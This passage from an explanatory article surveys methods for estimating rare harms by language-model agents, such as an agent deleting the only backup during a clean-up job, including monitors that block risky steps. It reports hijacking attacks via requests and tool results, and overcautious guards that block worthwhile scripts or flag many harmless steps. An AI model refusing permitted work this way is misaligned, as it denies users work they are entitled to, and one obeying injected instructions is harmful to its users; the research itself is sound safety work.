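where $L_0$ is low enough to include every text. The three-branch deletion from earlier has this form, with a 20% chance at each branch. Measuring a 20% chance three times is much easier than waiting for an event with a probability of 0.8%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related technique to variation in the prompt.

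*Weighted ensemble sampling* applies the idea while the model is still generating. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, describe a procedure that works like this for the clean-up script:

1. The program starts 100 simulations, each with a weight of 0.01, and the model extends them all by a few tokens.
2. The program groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to reach the event. Say 96 describe a routine clean-up and 4 mention the backup folder.
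3. It gives each group the same number of places. It copies the 4 texts until there are 50, and draws 50 from the 96.
4. It shares each group's total weight equally among its new members. The 50 backup texts get 0.04/50, or 0.0008 each, and the others get 0.0192 each.
5. The model extends the texts again, and the program repeats the grouping at set intervals until they end. The estimate is the total weight of the texts in which the backup is lost.

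If 25 of the 50 backup texts end in a deletion, and none of the others do, the estimate is 25 × 0.0008, or 2%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average for any grouping of the texts, though a poor grouping makes it noisier.

In tests with a small story-writing model, the choice of grouping determined whether the method needed fewer samples than direct sampling. The model produced a toxic story from one opening about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping the unfinished stories by how toxic they already were required more than twice as many samples as direct sampling, because a story's ending is hard to predict from its first few words. Grouping them by the model's internal activations first and by toxicity later required about half as many samples as direct sampling.

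Liu and colleagues report that the average of 40 runs with the better groupings was within about 4% of the reference value. This figure overstates the precision, since the reference comes from only about 13 toxic stories in a million. Estimates from single runs also varied by more than the probability itself. On three kinds of harmful request to Llama 3.1 8B, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples.

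Texts from weighted ensemble sampling also remain useful when the list of harms changes. They all come from the original model, so the developer can reuse them, with their weights, for an unbiased estimate. A simulator altered to report lost backups, however, may almost never report a stopped payroll run, so its simulations are of little use if the developer later adds that harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story after sampling in one test, the two methods that use an altered distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, while the weighted ensembles were 1% to 14% off.

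These methods cannot recover outcomes that truncated decoding has removed. Copying an unfinished text lets the model continue it more times, but if the decoding rule has excluded "delete" at that point, none of the copies can generate it there.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another approach: a program repeatedly edits a finished text and accepts or rejects each change. Yang and colleagues found that the method worked for moderately rare events but recorded none with a probability below about 1 in 100,000.

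### From hundreds of requests to tens of thousands

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be among many different requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from a much smaller test. For each test request, they measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score,

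$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

Suppose the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 requests and 1% among 1,000. On a straight line, each tenfold increase in requests raises the highest probability to a fixed power, which here is 2/3 because 0.001 to the power 2/3 is 0.01. The forecast is then 4.6% for 10,000 requests and 13% for 100,000.

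When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the single most dangerous request, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error of Jones and colleagues' method was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been very far off.

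A company that runs 100,000 clean-up jobs could use this method to forecast how likely its agent is to delete something in the riskiest job. The forecast wouldn't identify that job or add a new outcome to the simulations of any particular job. It also depends on later requests resembling the tested ones.

### Simulators that look for trouble

An agent planning an action may not know which harm to measure. ToolEmu, the 2023 test environment behind several of the scenarios in which agents acted unsafely, uses a language model to simulate the agent's tools. One version instructs that model to create situations in which the agent is likely to fail. A developer could give the same instruction to the simulator that an agent uses for planning. The simulator might well then generate a scenario in which the folder that the script is about to clear contains the only backup.

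Some evidence suggests that simulated consequences can expose a risk that a first answer overlooks. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) recreated the decision behind Volkswagen's emissions scandal without the year or the names. The model's first answer missed the danger and would have allowed the cheating. After the model received simulated consequences, its answer highlighted the legal and reputational risks. This is a single case, though, and the model may have recognized a famous scandal without the names.

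How often a harm occurs in such simulations depends on the simulator's instructions. If a simulator instructed to produce problems loses the backup half the time, the agent will refuse to run the script even when the backup is easy to rebuild and the job is worth doing. ARTIS, which trains simulators on extra failures, has the same side effect when failures happen by chance.

Other ways of identifying unlikely risks have similar limits. Verbalized sampling asks the model for a probability with each outcome, but that probability may be inaccurate. The verifier that Tang and colleagues placed between an agent and its tools flags risky steps without estimating how likely the harm is. Jones and colleagues raise the same problem with searches that optimize a prompt until a model misbehaves, which can find failures too rare to matter in practice.

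### A budget for the worst cases

Some recent systems try to control the worst outcomes across a whole task. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) considers jobs that several agents carry out in sequence, and looks for the combination of agents with the smallest loss in the tail, measured for example by CVaR, the average over the worst cases. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give an agent one risk budget for the entire task:

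1. The agent proposes an action, and the system samples 200 possible outputs for that step.
2. A set of rules and a second language model give each output a risk cost.
3. The system averages the worst 5% of the costs, with the greatest weight on the highest.
4. If the average is within the remaining budget, the agent goes ahead and the system deducts the cost of the step. If not, the agent must propose something else. After three failed attempts, the system ends the task with a safe reply.

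The system was tested mainly against attempts to hijack the agent. Averaged over four models, it reduced the success rate of attacks in the user's request from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of attacks hidden in tool results from 48.6% to 29.7%. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed. When a plain average replaced the tail measure, attacks in the user's request succeeded 78.9% of the time, about as often as with no defence. Part of this loss of protection may come from keeping the same budget, because an average is always lower than the tail and so stays within the budget more easily.

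Pan and colleagues draw the 200 outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. When a harmful output depends on a choice between two tokens, these settings remove the harmful token if its probability is below about 11%. In the six-token example, they remove both "fail" and "delete". The system therefore tries to measure the tail of the distribution after decoding has cut it off. Its success against attacks doesn't contradict this, because those attacks succeed in half or three-quarters of cases and so are not rare.

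With untruncated samples, the tail measure would instead be too cautious. At a 2% risk, about 4 of the 200 samples would end with a lost backup, and all 4 would be among the worst 10. If each loss is only 40 units, the plain average of those 10 is −13 (four losses of 40 and six gains of 5), so a tight budget would block a script that is worth running. Pan and colleagues also found that their system rejected more harmless steps when its budget was smaller. Even at their preferred setting, it flagged 36.7% of harmless cases in one test with GPT-4o, though the five rival defences flagged more.

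### Predicting a hazard before each action

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effects of an agent's actions without simulating them in text. It converts the task, the agent's observations and the proposed action into lists of numbers, and a small neural network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. Before each action, the network predicts what the summary will be afterwards. It then calculates one score for immediate danger and another for danger that has built up over several steps. The system allows, holds or blocks the action based on these scores. This takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for systems that generate text.

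The network learned from recorded tasks with labelled hazards. On new tasks from the same collection, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe runs and raised a false alarm on 3.7% of the safe ones. It usually intervened several steps before the first hazardous action. The test probably included few safe runs, since every false-alarm rate reported for that collection is a multiple of 1/27. On three other benchmarks, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 10% to 29% of safe ones.

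Such predictors can easily become too cautious. When Lin and colleagues removed the network's running summary, the system caught every unsafe run on one benchmark but also stopped 73.7% of the safe ones. Without the first stage of training, it stopped 92%.

When harm is rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. DreamGuard had a 76.9% detection rate and a 29.4% false-alarm rate on the benchmark where it did worst on false alarms. If 2% of an agent's runs were unsafe, only about one alarm in twenty would be correct at those rates. Lin and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using safe runs, which controls how often the system interrupts harmless work but doesn't turn its score into the probability that a particular action will cause harm. They mention two other systems, SafetyDrift and ProbGuard, that estimate the probability of a future violation, but over a hand-defined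 set of situations.

### From a possible harm to its probability

The methods differ in whether they produce a probability, and in what their authors tested them on.

| Method | What it produces | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | the model's probability of an event | a model's answers |
| Weighted ensemble sampling, Liu and colleagues | the model's probability of an event | stories and answers |
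| Extrapolation, Jones and colleagues | the highest probability among many requests | answers and multiple-choice actions |
| Trouble-seeking simulation, as in ToolEmu | examples of failure | agents' conduct |
| Risk budget, Pan and colleagues | a cost for the worst sampled outputs | attacks on agents |
| Hazard prediction, Lin and colleagues | a danger score | agents' runs |

None of the first three has been tested on a language model's predictions of what an action will do. Outside language models, this combination has been in use for longer. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning* used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a robot would collide with something on a planned path. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) developed versions for systems that make a long series of decisions and tested them on a control task. In such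 work, the engineer usually specifies the random disturbances, so their probabilities are known, which is not guaranteed when the simulator is a language model.

A trouble-seeking simulator could still supply the *q* that importance sampling needs. Suppose a developer generates the simulations by prompting an open-weight model to look for trouble, then calculates how probable each text would have been from the same model under an ordinary prompt. If a report of a lost backup has a probability of 0.025% under the trouble-seeking prompt and 0.001% under the ordinary one, its weight is 0.04, as in the earlier example. If the other reports have similar weights, the estimate falls from 50% to 2%, and the agent can weigh the loss properly. Angell and colleagues list prompting as a possible way to build *q*, but they didn't test it. The developer would have to turn truncation off under the trouble-seeking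 prompt to meet the condition on *q*, and the weights could still vary too much in long texts.

Even then, the estimate would be of the model's own probability. If the model assigns the loss a probability of 0.1% when the real risk is 2%, a perfect estimator will return 0.1%, and the agent will run the script.
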